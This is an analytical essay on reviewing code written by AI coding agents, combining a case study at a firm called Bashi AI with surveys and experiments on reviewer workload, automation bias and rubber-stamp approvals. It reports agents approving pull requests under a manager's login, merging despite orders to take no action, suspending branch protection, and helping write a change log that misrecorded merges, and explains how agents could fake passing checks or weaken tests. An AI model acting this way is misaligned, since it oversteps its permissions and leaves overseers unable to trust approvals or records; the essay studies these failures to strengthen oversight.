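E1 and E2 largely agreed about when review was worth doing. E1's useful reviews tested a claim against real data or repeated runs. In one agent-built pull request, CI had passed, but E1 ran a test five times and it failed three times. The pass had been "green by luck", and the team fixed the problem before merging. E2 said review mattered when they tested the change against something outside the diff, such as boundary values, and added little when they read the diff on its own "like a model would". A reviewer who tested Nadia's code by simulating a six-second reply would have been following E2's advice.

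According to E1, review did little when it meant re-approving an unchanged diff after a branch update, which took "close to zero effort". GitHub dismissed 106 approvals in the last three weeks of the study, 29 of them because of a commit that only brought the branch up to date.

E1 also approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a figure before the merge, because it would otherwise wrongly pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. Manji now advises reviewers to put conditions in a request for changes, which the gate can enforce.

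### How far the findings carry

These answers come from two people questioned by their manager, so they illustrate how review can work more than they measure it. The rest of the study also depends heavily on Manji, who directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with help from Claude, the model behind those agents. The code and transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the matching, and no auditor has assessed the evidence.

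The history of the gate's settings is probably the weakest part. The company's GitHub plan didn't give Manji access to the audit log through GitHub's API. He relied instead on the transcripts, which miss anything someone changed on the website, and on a change log that agents had helped write. The change log had wrongly recorded four merges as having passed the required check.

The main count is more trustworthy because Manji took the approvals and checks from GitHub's records, and he had little to gain from announcing, shortly before an audit, that agents had been approving changes in his name. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live product.

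The 27% figure doesn't generalize to other companies, because it reflects how three people happened to divide their reviews over two weeks. A team whose agents can't submit approvals would have a figure of zero, and a team that delegates more could have a much higher one. But the same gap can occur on any platform where agents use people's logins.

### Giving agents their own accounts

Telling agents what not to do had already failed at Bashi AI. In August, an agent told to research and take no action merged two pull requests. Thirty-five of the 45 standing corrections the team later wrote for its agents existed only as text.

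The obvious remedy is to stop sharing logins. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that security professionals have advised against sharing credentials for as long as passwords have existed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identifier and limited, temporary credentials, so that others can tell what it did, for whom, and with what authorisation. If Manji's agents had used separate accounts, GitHub would at least have shown which approvals they submitted.

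But a separate account can create a new loophole. Suppose the shop gives Nadia's agent its own account and the agent opens the pull request. The platform now treats the agent as the author, so Nadia could approve work she had ordered herself.

GitHub closes this loophole for its own agent by not counting the operator's approval. GitLab, a rival platform, instead makes the human the author of the merge request, its name for a pull request. GitLab's user guide, *Composite identity*, describes a combined credential that names both the agent and the person who started it, and allows only what both of them may do. The agent appears as the author of the commits. GitLab reasons that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI to write code is the same as writing it yourself. Its developer page, also titled *Composite Identity*, confirms that the aim is to stop people from approving their own agents'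 work. The combined credential doesn't cover everything; scheduled jobs, for example, run with no human user attached.

These rules exclude one person from approving but don't ensure that the approver is a person. Even if GitHub's rule had covered every agent, it would probably have let through all 71 merges at Bashi AI, because the pull requests came from the engineers' accounts and the approvals came from Manji's. The "other reviewer" may not be human on GitHub either. Since August, according to GitHub (2026), Copilot's reviewing function has been able to review pull requests from Copilot's own agent, and administrators can count its approvals.

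### Deciding whose approval counts

Manji points out that on GitHub, an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. An agent with its own account could therefore still approve a colleague's change, though more visibly. He proposes requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as code owners. Agents could still comment and approve, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule.

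The list needs careful upkeep. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that anyone with write access can approve changes to a file that has no owner. GitHub also skips any line of the list that contains a syntax error. The list needs an owner too, or an agent could propose a change to it and have someone outside the list approve that change. Because the list names accounts, GitHub would have counted approvals from Manji's agents as a code owner's if they had kept using his login. The list therefore works only if agents have separate accounts.

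### Keeping agents away from the gate

Agents at Bashi AI could suspend the gate because they had an administrator's login. GitHub's *About protected branches* notes that branch protection rules don't apply to administrators by default. A team can extend the rules to administrators, but an agent with administrator rights can reverse that, and both happened at Bashi AI. Manji therefore proposes that only people be able to change the gate's settings.

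An agent with ordinary write access may still be able to get around required checks. GitHub lets any person or program with write access report a check as passed, unless the team has specified which app must report it. A check that GitHub marks as skipped or neutral also satisfies the requirement. An agent may also be able to weaken the tests in the same pull request they are supposed to check, in which case a pass would prove little. A reviewer would have to notice the change in the diff.

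The rules also apply only to the branches a team selects. Bashi AI could extend them to its working branches, which would have stopped six of the seven quick merges on 14 October. Every step of a stack would then need a separate approval and test run, and E1 already found repeated approvals nearly worthless. GitLab can reduce the repetition by comparing the diff before and after an update and keeping the approval if the changes are the same.

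### Recording the decision

An agent could write "approved on Manji's instruction" in every review. Manji doesn't think this would be independent evidence, because the agent would be vouching for itself. A record of the decision has value only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use. The simplest such record is the person's own approval from an account no agent can access.

GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes a stronger safeguard, an option that makes approvers sign in again, with a password or through their company's login system, before each approval counts. The original request on GitLab did not concern agents. In it, a user explained that companies under US medical regulation had to show that the authorised person had approved a change, and not somebody else at a computer that was already logged in. An agent running under a developer's login is in much the same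 position as that other person.

Requiring people to sign in again before approving would stop an agent that has only an open session, but not one that can also get the password. Tom would have had to type his password before approving Nadia's change, but he could still have approved it without reading it. If a team required a new sign-in after every branch update, people might well start typing their passwords as automatically as they now click to approve.

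Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account. He plans to give them their own identity before the auditor tests the company's controls, and to disclose the approvals they submitted in his name.

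## How much code reviewers are asked to read

Even if the shop can prove that Tom himself approved a change, it still needs to know whether he had time to read it. That depends on how many changes arrive, how long they are, how often each one comes back for another review, and how many people share the reading. Agents have greatly increased the number and length of changes.

Some of the evidence is telemetry, data that software tools record as people work. Much of this telemetry comes from companies that sell ways to measure programmers' output. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys of what developers believe about their workload.

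### More changes, and longer ones

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one year, the number of diffs per developer per month at Meta rose 51% and the lines of code in each diff merged by a person rose 106%. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in diffs to AI agents. These are Meta's own figures, and the paper presents Meta's system for automatically approving low-risk changes, so the researchers had a reason to stress that reviewers were overloaded.

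The fullest independent record is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

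Three companies that sell engineering analytics report increases in the size or number of their customers' pull requests. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) found that the median pull request grew 64% between July 2025 and June 2026, from 44 lines to 72. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, also from DX, found that pull requests per engineer, weighted for complexity, rose 37%. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) used data from 22,000 developers to compare teams' periods of lowest and highest AI use. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* found the smallest increase in size, with AI-assisted pull requests 18% larger.

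| Developers studied | Who reports it | Number of changes | Size of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The company itself | +51% per developer | +106% |
| Mid-sized software company | Outside researchers | +109% per active developer | +74% (median) |
| DX customers | Vendor | +37% per engineer, weighted | +64% (median) |
| Faros customers | Vendor | +16% merged per developer | +51% (average) |
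| Jellyfish customers | Vendor | +113% with full AI adoption | +18% |

The rows measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. Even one vendor's figures can vary a lot between reports. Faros reported a 154% rise in the size of changes in 2025, though it warns that its two reports had different samples. But every row shows more and longer changes.

A median of 61 or 72 lines is still far below the limit of about 200 that Google treats as reasonable. Tom could read a change of median length properly in a morning. The trouble probably comes from the number of changes and from the minority that are much longer.

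### Review rounds and waiting time

He and colleagues found no sign of extra rounds of correction, which would add to reviewers' load. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, but went through about the same number of rounds.

The evidence on waiting is more mixed. Adams and colleagues say that the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell at Meta, though they don't give the figure, and that some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Faros found that as teams moved from low to high AI use, the median wait for a first review rose 157% and the median time in review rose 442%.

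I would be wrong to treat Faros's figures as measurements of reading.

Faros took its review times from task trackers such as Jira, so they measure how long a task stayed in the "review" column, including any time after the review ended but before someone remembered to move it. Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which leaves out any that stayed the same.

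A study by He and colleagues found a much smaller delay. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merge. This comparison would not show the effect of a queue that slowed everyone's changes equally, and the study reports that the company's overall cycle time also rose.

In public repositories, agents' pull requests are merged faster than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median time to merge was lower for agents' pull requests in every month it covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined were also merged faster on average, though the difference was negligible for Devin. These results don't show that companies' review queues are short, because public projects can merge simple changes quickly and time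 to merge excludes changes that were never merged.

The same wait may also feel worse than it used to. DX's customers rated review turnaround lower in mid-2026 than in late 2025. In Reock's report, Rafe Colburn of the online marketplace Etsy suggests this is because a delay that was tolerable when a change took two days to write feels unbearable when writing it takes ten minutes.

### What reviewers say about the load

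Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing. Of the respondents, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. The pull requests they reviewed were too large at least half the time, according to 47%.

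Developers don't seem to want to spend more time on code review. Houck's DX essay *What are code reviews even for?* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review, or roughly three hours in a 40-hour week. In a separate survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common.

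The technology publisher LeadDev asked directly about review capacity in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, VentureBeat). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the survey.

Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents. Half said developers were opening at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI, and 67% said pull requests had grown. Review had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%.

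Most respondents (82%) said developers at their organisation manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before a merge. However, 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. While 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system, 68% said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed a closer look.

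Almost half (47%) said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. This is consistent with the 82%, since a person may also review the code, and 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged.

Few organisations had settled how to review this code. Only 14% of respondents reported clearly defined standards that people applied consistently. Another 42% said their organisations applied guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team decided for itself. Twenty-four percent said their organisations tracked no review metrics. More tracked spending on AI tokens (30%) than defects that reached users (22%).

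LeadDev also asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and only 14% chose the person who approved it. In the shop, more of them would hold Nadia accountable than Tom, although such an arrangement may have no human approver.

CodeRabbit benefits commercially from a shortage of reviewers, and the 377 people who chose to answer the survey may not represent the industry. Even with a random sample, the 45% figure could be off by about five percentage points in either direction. The survey is stronger evidence that overloaded review is a common complaint than it is for any precise figure.

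### Turning lines into hours

If Meta's two increases applied to the same changes, each developer would submit about 3.1 times as many lines as before (1.51 × 2.06). This gives a rough idea of the extra reading for reviewers.

Suppose Tom used to spend eight hours a week reviewing code, the middle of the range in Newman and colleagues' survey. Their respondents already worked with AI, so the survey doesn't measure review time before AI, but eight hours is plausible. If Tom's reading speed and his share of the reviewing stay the same, 3.1 times as many lines will take him 3.1 times as long, or about 25 hours a week, whether he reads 100 lines an hour or 500.

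If the shop increased its reviewers by half, as He and colleagues' company did, Tom would still need nearly 17 hours. If it doesn't, and he still has only eight, something has to shrink:

- **Coverage.** Tom reads at his old pace but looks at only 32% of the lines. Someone or something else approves the rest, or nobody does.
- **Depth.** He looks at everything but gives 19 seconds to code that used to get a minute.
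- **Throughput.** He reads everything properly and lets the queue grow. Because each change is twice as long, he finishes about half as many as before, while his colleagues submit 51% more. Every week adds about 17 hours of unread code.

The true multiple at Meta could be lower. The size figure covers only diffs that a person merged, and the additional diffs may be shorter. Automatic approval also removes some of the reading. Reading time doesn't always rise in proportion to length, either. Tom can skim forty near-identical tests, but a long change to payment code may take him more than twice as long as a change half its size, because he has to work out how the parts affect each other.

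### What gave way in practice

At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that developers eventually merged fell much less, from 91% to 85%.

Because coverage fell, the doubled load per reviewer also overstates the extra work people took on. Allowing for the pull requests that no human reviewed, each reviewer's share rose about 1.6-fold.

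This might have done the company little harm. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and any gradual damage to the code.

Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to. More said this had become more common (47%) than less common (19%). Their answers showed no clear change in how often code was merged without a review they had wanted to give.

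Faros reports a 31% rise in pull requests merged without review by either a person or an agent, and calls it the most urgent finding about code quality before merging. But it doesn't say what share of merges went unreviewed before the rise. An increase of about 31% could be from 3% of merges to 4% or from 30% to 39%, and only the second would be alarming.

### Ways of cutting the load

Size limits are the most familiar remedy. Faros recommends giving agents explicit limits, and Houck points out that researchers have advised small changes for years. A limit makes each diff easier to follow, but splitting 600 lines into three pull requests still leaves Tom 600 lines to read. The limit reduces his reading only if it makes Nadia or her agent write less. Faros hasn't yet tested whether larger pull requests account for the rise in bugs it found, so its case for limits rests partly on older advice.

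Limits on change size can also conflict with slow tests. Reock notes that developers who expect an hour-long build tend to put more into each build. If the shop set a limit without speeding up CI, Nadia might wait three hours instead of one.

Stacked changes let an author divide a large piece of work without waiting for each approval, but they don't ensure careful reading. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved a stack of eight pull requests in ten minutes, though they averaged perhaps 165 lines each, within Google's guideline. Stacking may also lengthen the review queue, because the author can keep adding changes while the reviewer is reading the first one.

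Asking operators to review their own agent's work first is more promising. Osmani (2026) argues in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that a pull request without evidence that the code works just moves the work downstream. Newman and colleagues found that this sometimes happens, with 24% of respondents saying that at least half the time, an author could not explain or justify a change. Respondents rated moving work back to authors among the most helpful strategies, although this reflects their opinion, not a measured saving.

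Self-review increases the team's total review time if Nadia reads her agent's 600 lines carefully and Tom then does the same. The team gains if she deletes unneeded code or explains the change well enough that Tom doesn't have to reconstruct its purpose. She is well placed to do both because she knows what she asked the agent to do.

Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through a round of AI review before submitting. That may improve the code, but AI review has not clearly reduced reviewers' workload. Most of their respondents said it made their reviewing better and faster, yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull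 requests and 14% more comments on each. People also submitted about 8% more pull requests, which would use up some of any time the tool saved.

The most direct remedy is to limit how many pull requests a developer or agent can have open at once. Meta limits its automated code changes in a similar way, capping each type at between 10 and 2,000 diffs a day, but Adams and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the caps. Based on the figures above, a limit strict enough to let Tom read everything in eight hours would keep out about two-thirds of the new code. Developers would notice that immediately, whereas it might be months before anyone noticed Tom reading less thoroughly.

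A limit would also be hard to keep if managers rewarded output. One developer told Newman and colleagues about having to merge three pull requests a week. At He and colleagues' company, the target was the number of merged pull requests per engineer, so a developer who held changes back until someone had time to read them would have counted as less productive.

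## What reviewers check and what they miss

Even if Tom has time to read every line of Nadia's change, he could still miss the double payment, because none of the dozen lines looks wrong. To see the danger, he has to know or suspect that the payment company might collect the money and then be slow to reply.

Reviewers can rarely work out everything a change might do, so they rely on cues. They read the description, guess the author's intention, look closely at parts of the diff, check that the tests pass and compare the new code with code they know. Each of these cues is weaker when an agent wrote the change.

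### The cues reviewers rely on

When Nadia wrote her own descriptions, Tom could take a muddled one as a sign that she might not have understood the problem, and a clear one as mild evidence that she had. An agent can write a clear description of a change that doesn't work, so Tom can still use the description to learn what the change should do, but not to judge how much thought went into it.

Reviewers also find it harder to guess the intention behind agent-written code. A game developer interviewed for *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) said they would assume a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, since it took effort. The same code from an AI just looked strange to them. The assumption about people is reasonable because few programmers write complicated code for no reason, whereas an agent can produce it with almost no effort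 from its operator.

Most participants in that study said they read from top to bottom and followed the code into any function it called. In a long diff, a reviewer also has to choose where to slow down. When a model wrote the code, Tom's knowledge of Nadia's strengths and weaknesses gives him little help with that choice.

If an agent writes both the code and its tests, one wrong assumption can affect both. An agent that treats silence as a failed payment may well test its code against a stand-in for the payment service that answers immediately or never, and the code will then pass. Nadia's shop had the same gap when she wrote the code herself, so the weakness predates agents. But an agent can easily produce forty tests with that gap, and forty passing tests look more reassuring than two. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted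 their gaze from the code to the tests when they thought a machine had written the patch. That would be a poor strategy if the machine had also written the tests.

Finally, a reviewer who knows the rest of the software may notice problems that the diff doesn't show, such as that the shop already has a retry function or that every other payment call carries an identifier to prevent duplicates. It is unclear how often reviewers compare a change with existing code in this way. No study before *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) had measured whether reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests mention code outside the change.

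### Looking for bugs in an agent's code

Few experiments have directly tested whether people find the bugs in agent-written changes. In the closest, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automated checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input.

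The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the full list of requirements. Even so, they fixed the hidden defect in only 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round.

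People who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high among those who missed the defect as among those who fixed it, so a team could learn little by asking a reviewer how sure they were.

Time was a better guide to whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect, so it doesn't follow that five more minutes would have revealed the ones they missed. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did little to distinguish the two groups.

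Programmers with more skill in Python fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, Tom would review most carefully right after an agent had made an obvious mistake, and would soon become less careful after a run of good changes.

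These participants were operators, not reviewers, and most were less experienced than a typical professional reviewer. They also had advantages Tom would lack: a single function to check, a written list of requirements and, after the first round, proof that they had been missing things. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so participants had more reason to stay suspicious than Tom does if the shop's agent is usually right. The percentages therefore don't apply to pull requests, but pull request reviewers may well also miss defects while feeling highly confident.

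People have similar trouble judging model-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what should be true when the program runs. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49%, with similar confidence. If the result carried over to Tom, and an agent gave him a false assertion that a failed request never leads to a charge, he would have about an even chance of noticing the error.

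### Knowing that an AI wrote it

Khojah and colleagues tested whether labelling code as AI-written makes reviewers more careful. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files each, averaging 77 lines. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the label.

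Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by as much as 60% in one 25-line passage, and many said they had read it more thoroughly. The eye-tracking data didn't support that claim. Short jumps between the points where the eyes rest suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, but the jumps were about the same length with or without the label. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't count how many each person found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

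Some participants changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. The second group would have been looking for the kind of problem the retry code had.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a change and accept or reject a revision suggested in it. The researchers varied whether the suggestion was right or wrong, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the suggestion was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

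Complexity may matter because a reviewer can hold only so much in mind. *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance*, which concerns ordinary code review, presents the hypothesis that larger and more complex changes increase mental load and so worsen reviewers' performance. It also proposes that tools could reduce this load by showing the parts of a change in a better order. On this view, simplifying an agent's change before review would help reviewers more than labelling it, though a label can have other uses, such as telling Tom whom to ask.

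### Starting from an AI's review

Many reviewers now open pull requests that an AI has already commented on. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence.

The best-known experiment on this in code review is reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 29 developers and analysed 72 of their reviews of small Java and Python programs with planted problems, from duplicated code to logic bugs. In a third of the reviews, the developer worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). In the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written but presented as automatic, which listed every planted problem.

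Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who worked alone. ChatGPT's reviews had already listed 42% on average, so the developers added little. They kept most of its comments and tended to stay near the lines it had flagged. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone. Starting from ChatGPT's review led developers to report more problems in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

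ChatGPT missed some serious bugs, including one where a program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Current models would probably catch that, but better models don't remove the bias. Developers who received the complete list usually reported everything on it, so a good AI review can greatly improve the result. But if people mostly search where the AI has pointed, they are unlikely to find the bugs it missed.

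Neither kind of AI review saved time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. Reviewers would then still search for problems independently, but they would also have to spend the full reading time that most teams adopt these tools to save. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. Nobody seems to have repeated it with people using a 2026 model to review agents' pull requests, which is now the most important case.

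### What 239 practitioners say they do

Reviewers say they hold agents' changes to a higher standard. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* draws on the same survey, so the two papers are one body of evidence. Most respondents (78%) had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they considered AI-authored.

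Of the respondents, 65% said they initially trusted an AI-authored pull request less than a human-authored one, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted the AI-authored one more.

| Respondents who said they would... | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 53% | 16% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 29% | 55% |
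| Ask the author or operator to clarify difficult logic | 71% | 50% |
| Rewrite some of the logic themselves to check it | 11% | 21% |
| Block approval if they can't verify part of the change in time | 19% | 44% |
| Stop reviewing because ownership is unclear | 15% | 29% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests when a change was AI-authored, but fewer would approve such a change based on its tests. These answers are compatible because a reviewer can learn from a test without accepting it as proof.

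Respondents who explained why AI-authored changes were harder to approve most often cited missing knowledge of the project. They also mentioned code that looked right but wasn't, and the lack of an author who could explain it. For human-authored changes, 16% of respondents would find it useful for someone to state "I can explain and maintain this change", compared with 34% for AI-authored ones. The share who wanted a named maintenance owner was nearly the same for both.

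*Who Pays the Review Cost?* groups these complaints under the term "reviewability debt", meaning the work that submitters leave to reviewers when generated code arrives without a rationale, validation or an owner. Reviewability is separate from correctness. An agent's retry code could be correct and still leave Tom to work out why it retries once, test it himself and find somebody who understands it. A half-finished change can be easy to review if its author explains what is missing.

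Respondents said their willingness to review an AI-authored change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond CI and a person who would respond. The term is the researchers' interpretation of those answers, and they didn't measure how much work the debt creates.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and reviewers may act differently in practice. The survey put both versions of a question on the same page, always with human-authored changes first, so respondents could tell that it was comparing the two. In the experiments, people who described themselves as more thorough scanned the code in the same way, and an AI label didn't measurably change what they accepted. The surveyed reviewers may also have been thinking of more than a label, such as longer diffs and authors who couldn't answer questions.

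Even a sincere reviewer may not meet the standard that 55% of respondents chose. A reviewer who has overlooked a critical case can feel as sure as one who has reasoned through them all, as most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did when they missed a defect.

### Checks that add information

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that people approve agents' changes because the code looks correct, the tests pass and careful review takes too much effort. It concludes that agents should review the changes instead. The description of human reviewers is plausible, but another agent that sees only the same diff and tests may be misled in the same way.

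*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on whether the code contained a clue to the bug. In one function, the bug was the method used to estimate a rate between known values. The code was tidy and its logic sound, but the method broke a convention that appeared nowhere in the code. In all five reviews of this function, the AI raised a concern other than the bug and declared the function correct.

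Scenarios written in advance, which state what the code should do in particular cases, targeted each bug exactly. This was partly a result of the experimental design, since whoever wrote the scenarios knew which bugs they had to catch. The experiments are therefore good evidence that some bugs can't be detected without an outside statement of the rule, but weaker evidence that a team would think to write the rule down.

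Nadia's bug is of this kind, because "a late answer may still mean a successful payment" is a fact about the payment company that rereading her diff would not reveal. If somebody had put it in the task before the agent started, Tom could have checked the code against it, much as some of Khojah and colleagues' participants treated the prompt as a requirement and compared the code with it. A prompt is a weaker standard than a proper specification, because it may contain the same mistake as the code.

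One of the Bashi AI engineers pointed out that running the code on inputs the author didn't choose, such as a six-second reply, also adds information. Rerunning the agent's own tests adds much less, unless the first result was luck.

An agent's work record, which contains its messages, commands, failed attempts and test results, can suggest what a reviewer should test. Luo, Gao and colleagues studied these records in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026). In one case, an agent adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects, wrote that its new code would still respect any custom conversion rules developers had registered. A reviewing agent tested that claim by registering a rule that always produced the number 999. The old code returned 999, but the new code ignored the rule and returned 1.

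Across 339 agent-written changes, reviewing agents raised 23% of the concerns on a reference list when they had only the diff and the repository. They raised 26% when they had the full record, and 30% when that record was organised to link claims to evidence. The full record helped in only four of six combinations of coding and reviewing tools. A model compiled the reference list by comparing each change with a known good solution. All the reviewers were AI agents, so these results don't show whether the record would help a person or just give them more to read.

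Asking questions helps only if the answers come from a source other than the agent that wrote the code. If Tom asks why the server retries once and Nadia pastes in her agent's answer, he has another plausible explanation from that same agent. If she tells him that the payment company's documentation warns about slow confirmations, he has a reason to test a six-second reply.

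## Signs of rubber-stamp approval in repositories

Experiments can show what reviewers miss, but not how often they skip reading real changes. An approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer did not examine the change enough to justify approving it. If Tom had read only the title of Nadia's change, his approval would have been a rubber stamp even if the code had worked.

Researchers can't watch thousands of people read diffs, so they count reviewers' recorded activity on GitHub. Most use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from coding agents. The version used in most of these studies contains 932,791 pull requests, largely from the spring and summer of 2025. Studies that use AIDev share its flaws, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

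### Four signs and their innocent explanations

The most obvious sign is a merge with no recorded review, which Faros counted when it reported a rise in unreviewed merges. But Tom might have read the change at Nadia's desk or discussed it in the team's chat. And a project with one maintainer has nobody else to leave a review.

Approval without a comment is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say. Silence is evidently normal on GitHub, even when maintainers reject a change. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests and found no clear explanation in 67.9% of them. The share was similar for agents' changes (69.0%) and people's (62.4%). Some of these pull requests had been withdrawn by their authors without explanation.

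The speed of an approval can be more telling. Suppose Nadia's agent opens a pull request of 600 lines and Tom approves it 90 seconds later. He would have had to read nearly seven lines a second, which is too fast for anyone to understand them. But he may have read the branch before the agent opened the pull request, or 550 of the lines may be a data file that he could reasonably skim. A slow approval is even weaker evidence of how carefully he read, because the pull request may have been open for two days before he looked at it. Studies usually report the time to a decision, which includes the time before the reviewer starts reading.

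The last sign is a merge by the operator alone. If Nadia sets the task, merges the result and involves nobody else, no independent reviewer has read the change, though she may still have read every line in her own editor.

Comments can also make a review look more thorough than it was. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes a developer who asked Copilot to migrate some interface tests. The developer told the agent that the build was failing, and later that the tests were failing, and eventually accepted the change with two checks still failing. Those comments show that the developer had looked at the test results, but not whether the developer had looked at the code.

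Counting the signs can therefore show where evidence of reading is missing, but not how many approvals were rubber stamps.

### How often people visibly take part

The most cited figure comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, all in repositories with at least 100 stars (a star is roughly a user's bookmark). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by AI tools, and 15.9% had a person visibly taking part.

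Human participation was about as low in people's pull requests as in agents'. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, a person had taken part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. Agents' changes were slightly more likely to have a review of some kind (71% against 65%).

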